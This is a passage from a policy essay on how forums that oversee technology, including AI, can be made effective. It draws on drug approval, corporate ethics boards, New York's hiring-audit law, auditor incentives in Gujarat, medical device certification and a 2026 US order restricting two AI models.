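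When a product could greatly benefit people other than its maker, Henry and colleagues recommend easier standards for both approval and withdrawal, because strict ones discourage companies from testing at all. For Covid-19 vaccines, they favoured earlier approval and a quick move to learning from actual use. This is sensible if the regulator keeps watching and can act on what it learns. Aircraft certification is a less reassuring example. Henry and colleagues say it relies more on the threat of liability than on strict approval, and note that the US authorities certified the Boeing 737 MAX after less than two years of tests. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months of each other.

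### Why the threat of withdrawal fades

On the day of approval, the invented company has £300,000 to lose, which is how much more access is worth to it than its best alternative. Suppose it earns this evenly over five years. The committee asks it to test the detector on a new group of patients. The test costs £50,000, and skipping it raises the chance of losing access by 0.3.

| Time since approval | Value still at stake | Expected loss from skipping the test | Does the £50,000 test pay? |
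|---|---|---|---|
| None | £300,000 | £90,000 | Yes |
| Two years | £180,000 | £54,000 | Barely |
| Three years | £120,000 | £36,000 | No |

Access to data loses its value faster than this, because the company needs the scans mainly for training. Once the company has trained the detector, further access might be worth only £50,000 more to it than the alternative, and the threat of losing that access might be worth only £15,000. A hospital that pays monthly to run the detector keeps its leverage for longer, though it may find the system hard to give up.

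A forum may sometimes do better to renounce the threat of withdrawing access. In *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024) analyse activities whose harm becomes clear only after they have begun, when undoing them is costly. They work out when a regulator should commit in advance not to reconsider its decision.

Drug regulation offers some evidence on whether companies meet their obligations after approval. Since 1992, the FDA has given some drugs for serious diseases accelerated approval based on early signs, such as a shrinking tumour, if the company agrees to run a further trial to confirm the benefit. *Premarket Pivotal Trial End Points and Postmarketing Requirements for FDA Breakthrough Therapies* followed 52 such requirements, and most of the companies were not ignoring them. By January 2024, companies had fulfilled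 26, typically a little over two years after approval. Another eight studies were on schedule or awaiting the FDA's review, and the FDA had released companies from six requirements. Five studies were behind schedule and seven had not started, though those seven drugs had been on the market for a median of only about 13 months.

The delays may not be random, because a company with a weak drug can keep selling it until the trial is finished, and the result might end those sales. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* examined 102 uses of cancer drugs that eventually moved from accelerated to regular approval. Uses with low benefit or safety concerns at the start took longer. Companies with weak drugs could have been delaying their trials, but a trial can also usually detect a large benefit sooner than a small one. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug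 indications granted accelerated approval* describes concerns that approvals are withdrawn slowly when trials fail to confirm a benefit.

The FDA has a further hold over drug companies because they usually need its approval for their next product. The committee that controls access to the scans could have a similar hold. If the invented company also hopes to gain £200,000 from a future set of MRI images, and would lose that too, the threat rises from £15,000 to £75,000 and the test is worth its cost again. This works only if the committee remembers how applicants behaved and the company expects to return, and a start-up with a single product may never need the committee again.

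Even with this hold, the AI Now Institute finds that the FDA has the most power before a drug enters the market and significantly less afterwards. A forum that controls data should therefore ask for the most important evidence before approval. It could also release the scans in stages, so the company still has something to lose when the committee checks on it.

### What later applicants learn

In the model, the case law that the Ada Lovelace Institute expected would also strengthen applicants' incentive to take care. When the committee publishes its reasons, applicants waste less effort guessing what it will accept, and their care is more likely to satisfy it. The institute also hoped that good documentation would spread through the industry as companies copied one another.

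Its proposal might have limited this effect, because it suggested the committee could publish general observations about unsuccessful assessments as a group. An applicant would learn much less from reading that "several projects overlooked secondary uses" than from reading why the committee refused the company that left out life insurers. The FDA publishes more, reworking companies' internal documents for public release and adding its own analysis, which sometimes contradicts theirs.

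Precedents also let applicants copy the wording of successful assessments without doing the work behind them, which makes it harder for the committee to tell careful projects from careless ones. The committee would need to change its questions from time to time.

Even a drastic decision sets no useful precedent if the body that makes it gives no reasons. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence to provide two of its most capable models to any foreign person, and the company shut both down worldwide. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) quotes Anthropic's complaint that the letter "did not provide specific details of its national security concern". Other developers could see that the government was willing to act but could not tell what to change in their own models to avoid the same treatment.

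## What happens when the outside body can only advise?

Several technology companies have invited outsiders to question them without giving those outsiders any power to stop a project. In Bovens's terms, such a body can obtain and judge the company's account, but any consequences must come from elsewhere, such as the press or the company's own staff. The NHS committee would hardly need its power to refuse scans if pressure from these sources were enough to change what developers do.

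### Two panels at DeepMind and Google

DeepMind, a London AI company that Google bought in 2014, founded a health division in February 2016 and also announced a panel of independent reviewers. The division's best-known product was Streams, an app that alerted hospital staff when a patient's test results suggested kidney injury. The panel's first annual report (DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel, 2017) listed nine members, including the chair, former MP Julian Huppert, and Richard Horton, the editor of *The Lancet*.

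The panel could see almost everything. DeepMind Health's *Independent Reviewers* (2017), the company's reply to that report, describes the members as free to "ask any questions, explore any areas" and reach their own conclusions. Hetan Shah, then head of the Royal Statistical Society, told the Science Media Centre that the panel had unfettered access, its own budget and no non-disclosure agreements. DeepMind chose the members itself, but Suleyman and King (2017) said in *Independent Reviewers release first annual report on DeepMind Health* that the company had wanted people who "could be angry and critical".

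The panel could decide only what to put in its reports. Its second report (DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel, 2018) covered security, data governance and whether the Streams app was clinically useful, and came with a specialist firm's review of how people used the app. In *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*, King (2018) wrote that the first report had raised important questions about data governance and that the panel's challenges "make us better". That is the company's own description, and it is hard to find a decision that DeepMind clearly reversed because the panel objected.

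A regulator made the most serious finding about DeepMind's work with hospitals. According to BloombergQuint's *Alphabet's DeepMind Should Clarify Profit Model, Panel Says* (2018), the UK's privacy watchdog found in 2017 that one hospital had illegally transferred millions of patient records to the company. The hospital, the Royal Free in London, had started working with DeepMind seven months before the advisory panel existed, so the panel can't be blamed for the original arrangement, but it also had no power to end it.

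In June 2018 the panel asked DeepMind to clarify how it planned to make money from health care. Royal Free London records that the move of Streams and its team to Google Health was announced five months later. DeepMind said that a panel designed for a British organisation was unlikely to suit a global one, and the panel ended. The panel had spent two years examining Streams but had no vote on the move, which decided who would control the app.

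On 26 March 2019 Google announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, eight outsiders who were to meet four times that year to discuss the ethics of its AI work. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender rights and immigration. Another member resigned. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had met, so it never reviewed or changed any of the company's AI work. The employees had no formal role in overseeing Google's AI, but they had far more influence than the council, probably because Google needed their work but not the council's advice.

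### Axon's board wins once and then loses

Axon, an American maker of Tasers and police body cameras, had an AI ethics board of about a dozen academics, lawyers, activists and former police officials. In 2019 the board advised Axon not to put face recognition on body cameras because the technology was too inaccurate and biased, and Axon agreed. Axon's founder, Rick Smith, held the product back even though police forces wanted it, which makes this the best evidence in any of these cases that advice alone can keep a product off the market.

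The board's next big disagreement with Smith was over a drone armed with a Taser. According to The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023), the board spent more than a year considering a pilot study with police, and in spring 2022 a majority recommended against it. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Smith announced that Axon would develop the drones for use against mass shooters, comparing them to fire sprinklers. The board had never considered this use, although Fortune (2022) traces the idea to a book Smith published in 2019. The plan also involved surveillance cameras in and around schools.

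Axon had promised to consult its ethics board, but the members said it "bypassed" that commitment (Policing Project, *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company's Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones*, 2022). They had pleaded with the company before it announced its plan for Taser-equipped drones. Nine of them resigned on 6 June 2022, and Axon halted the project. They said they had "lost faith in Axon's ability to be a responsible partner" (Fronteras Desk, *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*).

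Smith stopped only after the board's vote and private pleading had failed and the members had resigned publicly, during a national argument about school shootings. The effect of the resignations is hard to separate from that of the wider criticism. Members can also resign only once, and by doing so these members gave up whatever influence they still had over Axon. Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) says they had influenced some of the company's decisions "for a time". By September 2023 Axon had bought a company that makes military drones.

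Axon has since returned to face recognition. On 2 December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, announced a limited trial of Axon body cameras with the technology. Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025) describes the trial as a test of feasibility. The same day, Smith (2025) wrote in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras* that Axon had paused in 2019 because the technology was not ready, and that the company was now resuming its evaluation. He called the Edmonton trial early-stage research rather than a product launch.

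Axon may not have broken its word, because the board objected partly to the technology's errors, and face recognition has become more accurate since 2019. But Barry Friedman, the law professor who used to chair the board, said in an Associated Press report carried by the Daily Herald that Axon was going ahead without enough public debate, testing or expert vetting. An advisory board cannot make a company consult it again when the technology improves.

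Alberta's privacy commissioner also objected to a facial recognition trial by Edmonton police, saying they had not obtained approval for it, according to Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial*. The outcome of the trial in 2026 is unclear.

### Meta's Oversight Board

The Oversight Board, which rules on what people may post on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, has more power than the other company bodies. Facebook, now Meta, announced it in 2018. According to the Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, people inside the company had accepted that executives should not make such important content decisions by themselves. The Board took its first cases in October 2020. Meta has committed to obey the Board's rulings on whether a post stays up or comes down. It must also reply to the Board's policy recommendations, but it can reject them.

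*What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, by two of the Board's members (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026), reports more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations. By the Board's own count, Meta has adopted about 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part. That is a good record for advice, but a small concession counts the same as a complete change of policy. Every recommendation also has equal weight, so a company could score well by accepting many cheap recommendations and rejecting the few expensive ones. Meta's own *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) lists 326 recommendations that the company had responded to by the end of 2025, but these responses can include refusals.

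Some of the advice has had effects that Meta can measure. The Board wanted users to get more specific notices when Meta removes a post because a government says it breaks local law. Turner reports that the rate at which Meta notified users rose over one year by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram.

The binding decisions cover very little of what Meta does, since the Board has issued fewer than one a week on average. Meta still makes the larger choices itself. In January 2025 it ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. The Board could only comment afterwards, and in April it criticised Meta for announcing the changes hastily. Later that year, when Community Notes had already replaced fact-checking in the United States, the Board agreed to advise on extending the system to other countries.

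In 2026 the Board and its members turned to AI. Yoshino and Lemos argue that overseers of AI companies should make binding decisions, under standards the company cannot change at will, and publish their reasons. They also want funding that the company cannot take back, and fixed terms for members, whom the company could remove only for cause. They criticise the trust that Anthropic set up to hold itself to its mission, because its governing agreement is secret, its trustees serve for only a year and shareholders can override it. In *Tying Tech to the Mast* (2026), Nossel, another member, also used the Board's experience to assess what AI oversight would need. In October the Oversight Board published an open letter to the people building AI, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026).

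The request for binding powers deserves attention because it comes from people with years of experience giving advice. But they also have an interest in the answer, because the Oversight Board's *What We're Working on Next* includes plans for guidance to the whole industry and more work on AI. Their model also may not transfer well to AI. Meta risked little by promising to obey, since restoring one deleted post has almost no effect on its business. An AI developer would risk far more by promising to obey a body that could delay its next model, so it would have a much stronger reason to break the promise or never make it.

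### Published audits that nobody judges

New York City relied on publication instead of a panel. Its Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion must have an independent auditor test it every year, and must post the results online and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 50% of the men and 35% of the women, the women's "impact ratio" is 35/50, or 0.7. Under an American convention called the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate possible discrimination.

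Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though that might break other laws. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection can fine employers $500 to $1,500 per violation per day if they don't publish an audit or notify candidates. But nobody has the job of reading the audits and deciding whether the tools are acceptable. Job seekers are supposed to read the results themselves and avoid employers with biased tools.

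Anyone who wanted to use the audit reports and notices to candidates would first have to find them. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students searched for them as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They covered 391 employers in October and November 2023 and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

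The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law. Some may not have used such tools at all, and some may have sent the notice only to people who applied, and the students did not apply. The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about shops or warehouses. It also included some employers the researchers already knew had published audits, which may have raised the count.

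Employers also have a lot of freedom to decide that the law does not apply to them. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's. Two employers can use identical software and only one of them has to publish an audit. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The researchers call the result "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count the employers that comply but cannot tell which of the others are required to.

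Only 9 of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fell short of 0.8. Some of the auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer in New York had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began looking, though the researchers could not find out why.

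An employer with a bad result has good reason not to publish it, because doing so could help a rejected candidate sue for discrimination. Staying silent risks a fine of at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, and only if the city finds out. The incentive is the same as in the model where fines for known harm discourage a company from investigating, except that here the company may investigate and then hide the result. The law did change some behaviour. One company told the researchers that it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York.

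In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law, Local Law 144, from July 2023 to June 2025. He called the enforcement ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's complaints line never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

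The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. All 32 were known to have published audits, so the department was checking employers that had at least tried to comply. According to DiNapoli's newsletter, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, the department had particular trouble identifying violations when employers did not disclose that they used AI.

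It is not entirely clear how much more the department could have done. *Null Compliance* describes the law as giving it no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller's auditors concluded that it could have looked for violations itself and rarely did. The department replied that it lacked resources and had seen no evidence of widespread non-compliance. This is a weak defence, because most test complaints did not reach the department and it had reviewed only employers that published. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to study why it received so few complaints or to create a process for finding violations without complaints.

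Enforcement may now get stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes the department under its new commissioner, Sam Levine, as more aggressive, better funded and staffed, and interested in algorithmic decisions. More inspections would probably lead employers to publish more audits, but the city would still have no body that could order an employer to stop using a biased tool.

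### When advice is enough

Advisory bodies have some advantages, and the most obvious is speed. DeepMind announced its panel on the same day as its health division. By contrast, New York passed its law in late 2021 and delayed it twice before it took effect, and the NHS imaging committee does not appear to have decided any applications.

Companies may also be more open with people who cannot block them. Axon let its board study the drone for more than a year before the public heard of the new plan, and DeepMind gave its reviewers access that a company facing a possible refusal might have resisted. By contrast, a company applying for scans has a strong reason to leave out a planned deal with an insurer. The silence of employers in New York suggests that companies do withhold information that could hurt them, since publishing an honest audit there could expose them to lawsuits. A body with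 power over access may therefore struggle to get information that an advisory body gets by asking, though only while the company is willing to share it.

Finally, an adviser can sometimes prevail because the company wants to protect its reputation. Suppose dropping a product would cost a company £2m in profit, while a public row about it would cost £5m in lost contracts. The company should drop the product if it thinks the chance of a row is above 40%. If dropping the product would cost £20m, the company would keep it even if the row were certain. An adviser who has to keep quiet can hardly threaten a row, so DeepMind's decision not to impose non-disclosure agreements mattered.

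Advice has the best chance early in a project, before the company has spent much money or the chief executive has publicly promised the product. It also helps if board members can speak freely and somebody the company depends on is listening. Axon's 2019 decision not to put face recognition on its cameras fits this fairly well, since the company had not yet added the technology and said it was not ready. By June 2022, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, had advocated drones in schools for about three years, and the company halted the plan only after most of the board resigned. Frontier model developers that commission voluntary audits rely on similar pressures.

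Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* argues for an independent layer of oversight between companies that regulate themselves and governments that act when it suits them. This layer does not need formal powers of its own if someone who has them agrees to act on its findings. For example, the Royal Free could have made its contract for Streams conditional on a satisfactory annual report from DeepMind's reviewers. The reviewers would have kept their access to the company and their freedom to publish, and DeepMind would have risked losing the contract if it ignored them.

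## Who should appoint, pay and check the forum?

DeepMind chose its own reviewers. If the Royal Free had made its Streams contract depend on their annual report, DeepMind would have had a strong interest in whom it chose. Developers have a reason to capture any forum with power over access, and bribery is only the crudest way to do it. Members may also lose their independence because they hope for a job with the developer, rely on its engineers to explain the system, or come to like them.

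The forum also needs independence from the deploying institution and the current government. A hospital that is short of radiologists has a reason to want the tumour detector approved. A government may want to help a company it favours or punish one it dislikes. A forum can be free of one of these pressures and still give in to another. The NHS imaging committee, for example, might have been independent of developers but still favoured what the NHS wanted.

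### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on independence from the company under examination comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. In 1995 farmers there went to court because the government was not stopping factories from dumping waste into an irrigation canal. *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from 3ie, which helped fund the later research, reports that the Gujarat High Court ordered polluting plants to have outside auditors check them, in addition to the state regulator's own inspections.

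*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a system in which each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The safeguards were strict on paper. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off a firm that filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

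An invented example shows why the threat of striking off had so little effect. Suppose an auditor would lose £80,000 in future fees by giving a client an unfavourable report, and a false report has a 5% chance of being discovered. The penalty would have to exceed £1.6m before honesty made financial sense. If the client had no say over the auditor's future work, a much smaller penalty would be enough.

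Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. Their sample was all 473 plants in two industrial regions that appeared to need this kind of audit. They picked about half at random and changed the rules there for 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
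- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the colleges' readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The colleges also made surprise checks at some plants under the old rules, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with the plants' actual pollution. For airborne particles, auditors under the old rules reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit, while the colleges found 59% over it. Across all pollutants, about 29% of auditors' readings under the old rules falsely showed a plant to be complying.

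Most of the auditors' particle readings (73%) fell just below the limit. The colleges' readings did not bunch in the same way, so Duflo and colleagues ruled out the possibilities that the plants were cleaning up only as much as they had to, or that a captured regulator had set a limit they could just meet. Without the colleges' readings, an outsider could not have told lying auditors from a captured regulator.

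The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules. Recruiting more honest auditors therefore cannot explain the improvement. Earlier writers had argued that auditors deeply involved with a client find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. The Gujarat result suggests that incentives also matter a great deal, although some false reporting continued.

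Plants under the new rules also polluted less, and the reduction was mainly in water pollution. About six months after the last audits, the average difference was 0.21 standard deviations. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, by J-PAL, the research network behind the study, describes this as a 28% reduction. The 0.21 estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants. It shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 if their most extreme readings are capped, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

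The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the worst polluters made nearly all the reductions. They faced the greatest risk of punishment. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was under one and a half times the limit. Honest audits changed plants' behaviour where the regulator was likely to act on the results.

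Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. Each change probably depends on the others. If plants could still choose their auditors, a fixed fee would not stop them from looking for a lenient one, and auditors whom nobody checked could take a higher fee and invent the readings as before. Some separate evidence supports paying auditors for accuracy, because reported pollution at the plants under the new rules jumped when that pay began. The researchers tentatively put the cost at $1,300 a plant and the benefit at $7,300.

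### What carries over to AI

When AI developers or employers choose and pay their own auditors, those auditors face the same temptation as the ones in Gujarat. A health service could instead charge every applicant a fixed fee, pool the money and assign assessors by lot. A second team could then check the assessors' work by running the tumour detector on the same scans and recounting the missed tumours.

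The re-checks are harder to copy. A pollutant has a legal limit and a standard way to measure it, so two honest auditors should get similar readings, but honest assessors could easily disagree about whether a company should sell its detector to insurers. Paying them to agree would reward each for guessing the other's opinion. Paying for accuracy therefore suits the parts of an assessment that can be measured twice, and a forum has to check the rest by reading the assessor's reasons.

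Gujarat also had plenty of auditors, with 34 firms available in the second year, and each audit took about three days of visits. Far fewer people can examine a frontier model properly, and they may need weeks to learn how it works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where getting to know a client is expensive. That would save money but also give the auditor and the developer more time to become friends.

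The reform also did not bring in plants that avoided audits altogether. Around 30% of plants filed no report in a given year under either set of rules, and the researchers suspect that these included especially dirty ones. Random assignment would do just as little to bring in a developer that never applies.

### A certifier that the manufacturer hired

Medical device certification in Europe has the same weakness as the old audits in Gujarat. The manufacturer chooses and pays a notified body, a private organisation that governments authorise to certify devices. Some devices cannot go on sale without a certificate, so the notified body has power over their access to the market.

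The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) used the German firm TÜV Rheinland, which certified that PIP's breast implants met safety rules. But PIP had filled implants with industrial-grade silicone, which is cheaper and more dangerous than medical-grade silicone (Hielard and Taix, 2018). According to *Skin deep*, a case report on one patient, the implants came off the market from March 2010, after the UK's device regulator received many complaints that they ruptured early.

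TÜV maintained that its job was to inspect the manufacturing process, not the implants. A French appeal court cleared it of liability (Medical Xpress, *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare*, 2015), but France's highest court disagreed in 2018 and ordered a retrial. As Jones Day (2019) explains, TÜV had claimed to have checked PIP's records of raw materials, so it should have looked further. It might then have noticed that PIP's purchases of approved gel bore no relation to the number of implants it sold.

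In 2021 another appeal court ordered TÜV to pay €3,000 each to more than 13,000 women, about €39m in total, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021). The litigation continued, and TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) notes that different appeal courts reached very different decisions that year. Meanwhile, French criminal courts recognised TÜV as a victim of PIP's fraud, according to Citeline's *French Supreme Court Finalizes PIP Fraud Rulings And Executive Sentencings*.

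The PIP case is weaker evidence than Gujarat about the effect of who pays, because it has no comparison group. PIP also set out to deceive its certifier, so a certifier paid by the state might have missed the fraud too. But comparing PIP's gel purchases with its implant sales takes only simple arithmetic, and a certifier has little to gain from doing it when the client can take its business elsewhere.

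The rulings gave certifiers a reason to be more careful. CMS's *French PIP/TÜV decision* warns them that a manufacturer's fraud is not necessarily a defence if a thorough inspection would have uncovered it. The same rule could discipline an assessor that approved a bad AI system without inspecting it properly. But it is a slow check, since French courts were still deciding PIP cases in 2024, fourteen years after the implants came off the market.

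### When the hospital or police force is the judge

If the developer doesn't control the fee, someone else must. The deploying institution may also have a conflict of interest, even though it doesn't profit from selling the product. Suppose a hospital has already announced the tumour detector and left two radiology posts unfilled in expectation of it. A refusal would embarrass the managers, who may control the panel's budget and appointments. A police force that asks its own committee about face recognition has a similar conflict.

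When Gujarat expanded the reform, it addressed a similar problem by using software to assign the auditors. J-PAL stresses that this removes discretion from the regulator as well as from the auditors. A health service could likewise send each hospital's application to a panel from another region. It could also set the panel's budget for several years at a time, so that no hospital could cut it after an unwelcome decision.

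Developers can still provide the money. In Gujarat, plants now pay a fixed fee for their audits, and the important change is that they can't choose the auditor. On the same principle, a compulsory levy on AI developers would be reasonably safe, but a voluntary donation would not, because a developer could stop it at any time.

### Can a regulator be independent of the president?

Public funding and public appointments make a forum depend less on developers but more on politicians. In September 2026 two American law professors proposed different ways to avoid this.

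In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, Cass Sunstein (2026) says he wants Congress to create a five-member commission that could investigate AI companies, demand reports, make rules, impose fines and issue emergency orders. He leaves open whether it should license AI systems and whether AI companies should pay for it. He prefers five members to a single head because they would deliberate more and bring more points of view. He also sees a good argument for making the commission independent, to reduce political pressure on it.

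However, Sunstein doubts that Congress can constitutionally do so, because the Supreme Court has thrown independent agencies, except the Federal Reserve, into "the constitutional garbage heap". As a substitute, he suggests the president could publicly promise to remove members only for good cause, though he admits that nobody could enforce this. A president who broke the promise would suffer some political damage. But members would need the promise most when the commission refused something the president badly wanted, which is also when the president would be most tempted to break it.

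*Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis, 2026) starts from the same ruling, *Trump v. Slaughter*, which the court decided in June. Stavros Gadinis objects that every proposal for a federal AI regulator, including those in Congress, leaves final authority with an official whom the president can fire at will. He would rather have an independent board write safety standards and a corps of auditors check that developers meet them.

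His model is international accounting. The profession set up its own standards committee in 1973, and for 25 years it was "a club". The US Securities and Exchange Commission then refused to recognise its rules unless it changed. From 2001 the members of the new board worked full-time, gave up their ties to accounting firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. In 2009 a group of public regulators gained a veto over who sits on the board, but no other power over it. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use the board's standards.

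This is an attractive way to limit political interference, because a government can require the standards or drop them but cannot easily change them quietly for one company. A standards board cannot keep an unsafe model off the market by itself, so government must still use its legal power to make developers comply. Similarly, the accountants' club was reformed only after a government regulator's refusal.

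A system modeled on accounting would inherit its weakest part, because companies still hire and pay their own auditors. Duflo and colleagues knew of no third-party audit market that worked differently. Gadinis's board would therefore also need something like Gujarat's central pool for paying auditors. Otherwise, independent people would write the standards, but the auditors checking compliance would have the same incentives as TÜV.

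### A decision without reasons

The US government's treatment of Anthropic in June 2026 shows what can happen when a body under political control has power over access and no duty to explain itself. The Commerce Department's letter led Anthropic to shut down two models worldwide within hours, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the government had not published the order, the reason for it or its legal basis.

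Anthropic had to work out what the government's objection was. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said it understood that somebody had found a way around one model's safeguards, and argued that other companies' models could do the same things without such a workaround. The export control official Jeffrey Kessler later told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler also said the letter had not needed review by other departments. Four members of Congress from both parties asked what standards and threshold of evidence the department had used, according to the Office of Congressman Sam Liccardo's *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026). The department ended the order on 30 June, after about two and a half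 weeks of negotiation.

Scientists in Britain and other people who had no part in the dispute also lost access. On 7 July the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published *Science diplomacy* (2026). Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access 'at a whim'* (2026) reports that the committee warned that another country could cut British researchers off from key technologies, and gave the American restrictions as an example. A British laboratory that relied on one of the models could not question the Commerce Department, learn its reasons or appeal.

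The department had plenty of consequences to impose, but it did not first give Anthropic a proper chance to hear the case against it and reply. It also gave no account of its own conduct to the people it affected. In Bovens's terms, the department was exercising control rather than holding Anthropic accountable, though that control may have been justified.

Using power in this way can also weaken it, because an American threat to cut off access will count for less if other countries find alternatives. The MPs concluded that Britain needs a plan for building its own capabilities in critical technologies, which would give it more to fall back on if it lost access. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, likewise argued that the episode encourages other countries to develop their own models or find other suppliers.

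Officials sometimes have good reasons for secrecy, since publishing a way around a model's safeguards could help attackers. They could still give the details to the company and a court in private, and publish a summary. The MPs similarly suggested that ministers could share Britain's plans on sensitive technologies in confidence with Parliament's intelligence and security committee. Anthropic said it supports a government power to block unsafe models through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A company will prefer a process it can contest, but those conditions would also benefit the people who depend on its models.

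### Seats, votes and paid panels

Members of the public could also counterbalance developers, institutions and governments, either by holding seats on the forum or by advising it through a panel.

A seat gives somebody access to the papers and the discussion. A patient who sees the company's application can ask about insurers before the vote and, if the confidentiality rules allow it, tell outsiders afterwards if the committee ignored the question. When there are few public members, their votes matter less than they appear to. The NHS design gave patients two votes out of eleven, with six needed to decide. If both patients vote the same way, they change the result only when four or five of the other nine want to approve. On a divided committee, where each of the nine independently has a 50% chance of favouring approval, that would happen about half the time. On a committee that already leans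 towards the developer, where each has an 80% chance, it would happen about 8% of the time.

Panels have no vote, but they can include many more people. Paying panellists matters because an unpaid panel would mostly attract people with free time and strong opinions. How organisers choose them matters too, because a hospital that invites its most loyal volunteers will hear fewer objections than one that recruits widely. A patients' charity also has a conflict of interest if it takes donations from the developer.

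Participation is token when nothing the participants say could change the decision. For example, the organisers might consult people after signing the contract, or ask about the wording of a leaflet when the real issue is whether to use the system at all. The forum might also thank the panel for its views and never answer them. A simple remedy is to make the forum reply in writing to each of the panel's main objections, and say what it changed or why it changed nothing.

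The public can also check a forum from outside. Farmers in Gujarat changed how the pollution board worked without having a seat on it. They took the state to court, and the audits followed. 3ie describes how civil society groups continued with further legal action and complaints in the press, and in 2004 the High Court opened another case on its own initiative. This took years and did not fix the audits by itself, but it probably did more than a minority vote on the board would have. People affected by an AI system would gain a similar power if they could challenge an approval.

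### Who judges the judges?

Most checks on a forum depend on it giving reasons. If the imaging committee writes only "refused", the company cannot tell whether the committee misunderstood its evidence, and an appeals body has no reasoning to review. If the committee publishes its reasons, people outside the case can compare decisions and might notice, for instance, that it demanded tests on older scanners from a start-up but not from a large company.

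An appeal can catch mistakes exposed by the forum's reasons for a decision. Sunstein would let courts review his commission's rules and fines, and probably its emergency orders. Judges are good at deciding whether a body followed its own rules and had evidence for its conclusions, but not at deciding whether a tumour detector is accurate enough, so technical disputes need an appeals panel with its own experts.

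Both sides should be able to appeal, which the NHS design did not allow. If an appeals body can overturn only refusals, committee members who dislike being overruled have a reason to approve more. Opening appeals to patients would correct this, but appeals would need a short deadline so that opponents could not hold up every useful system. Review can be very slow. The leaders of Gujarat's pollution board approved the audit reforms in 2012 but had to wait until 2015 for the High Court's permission.

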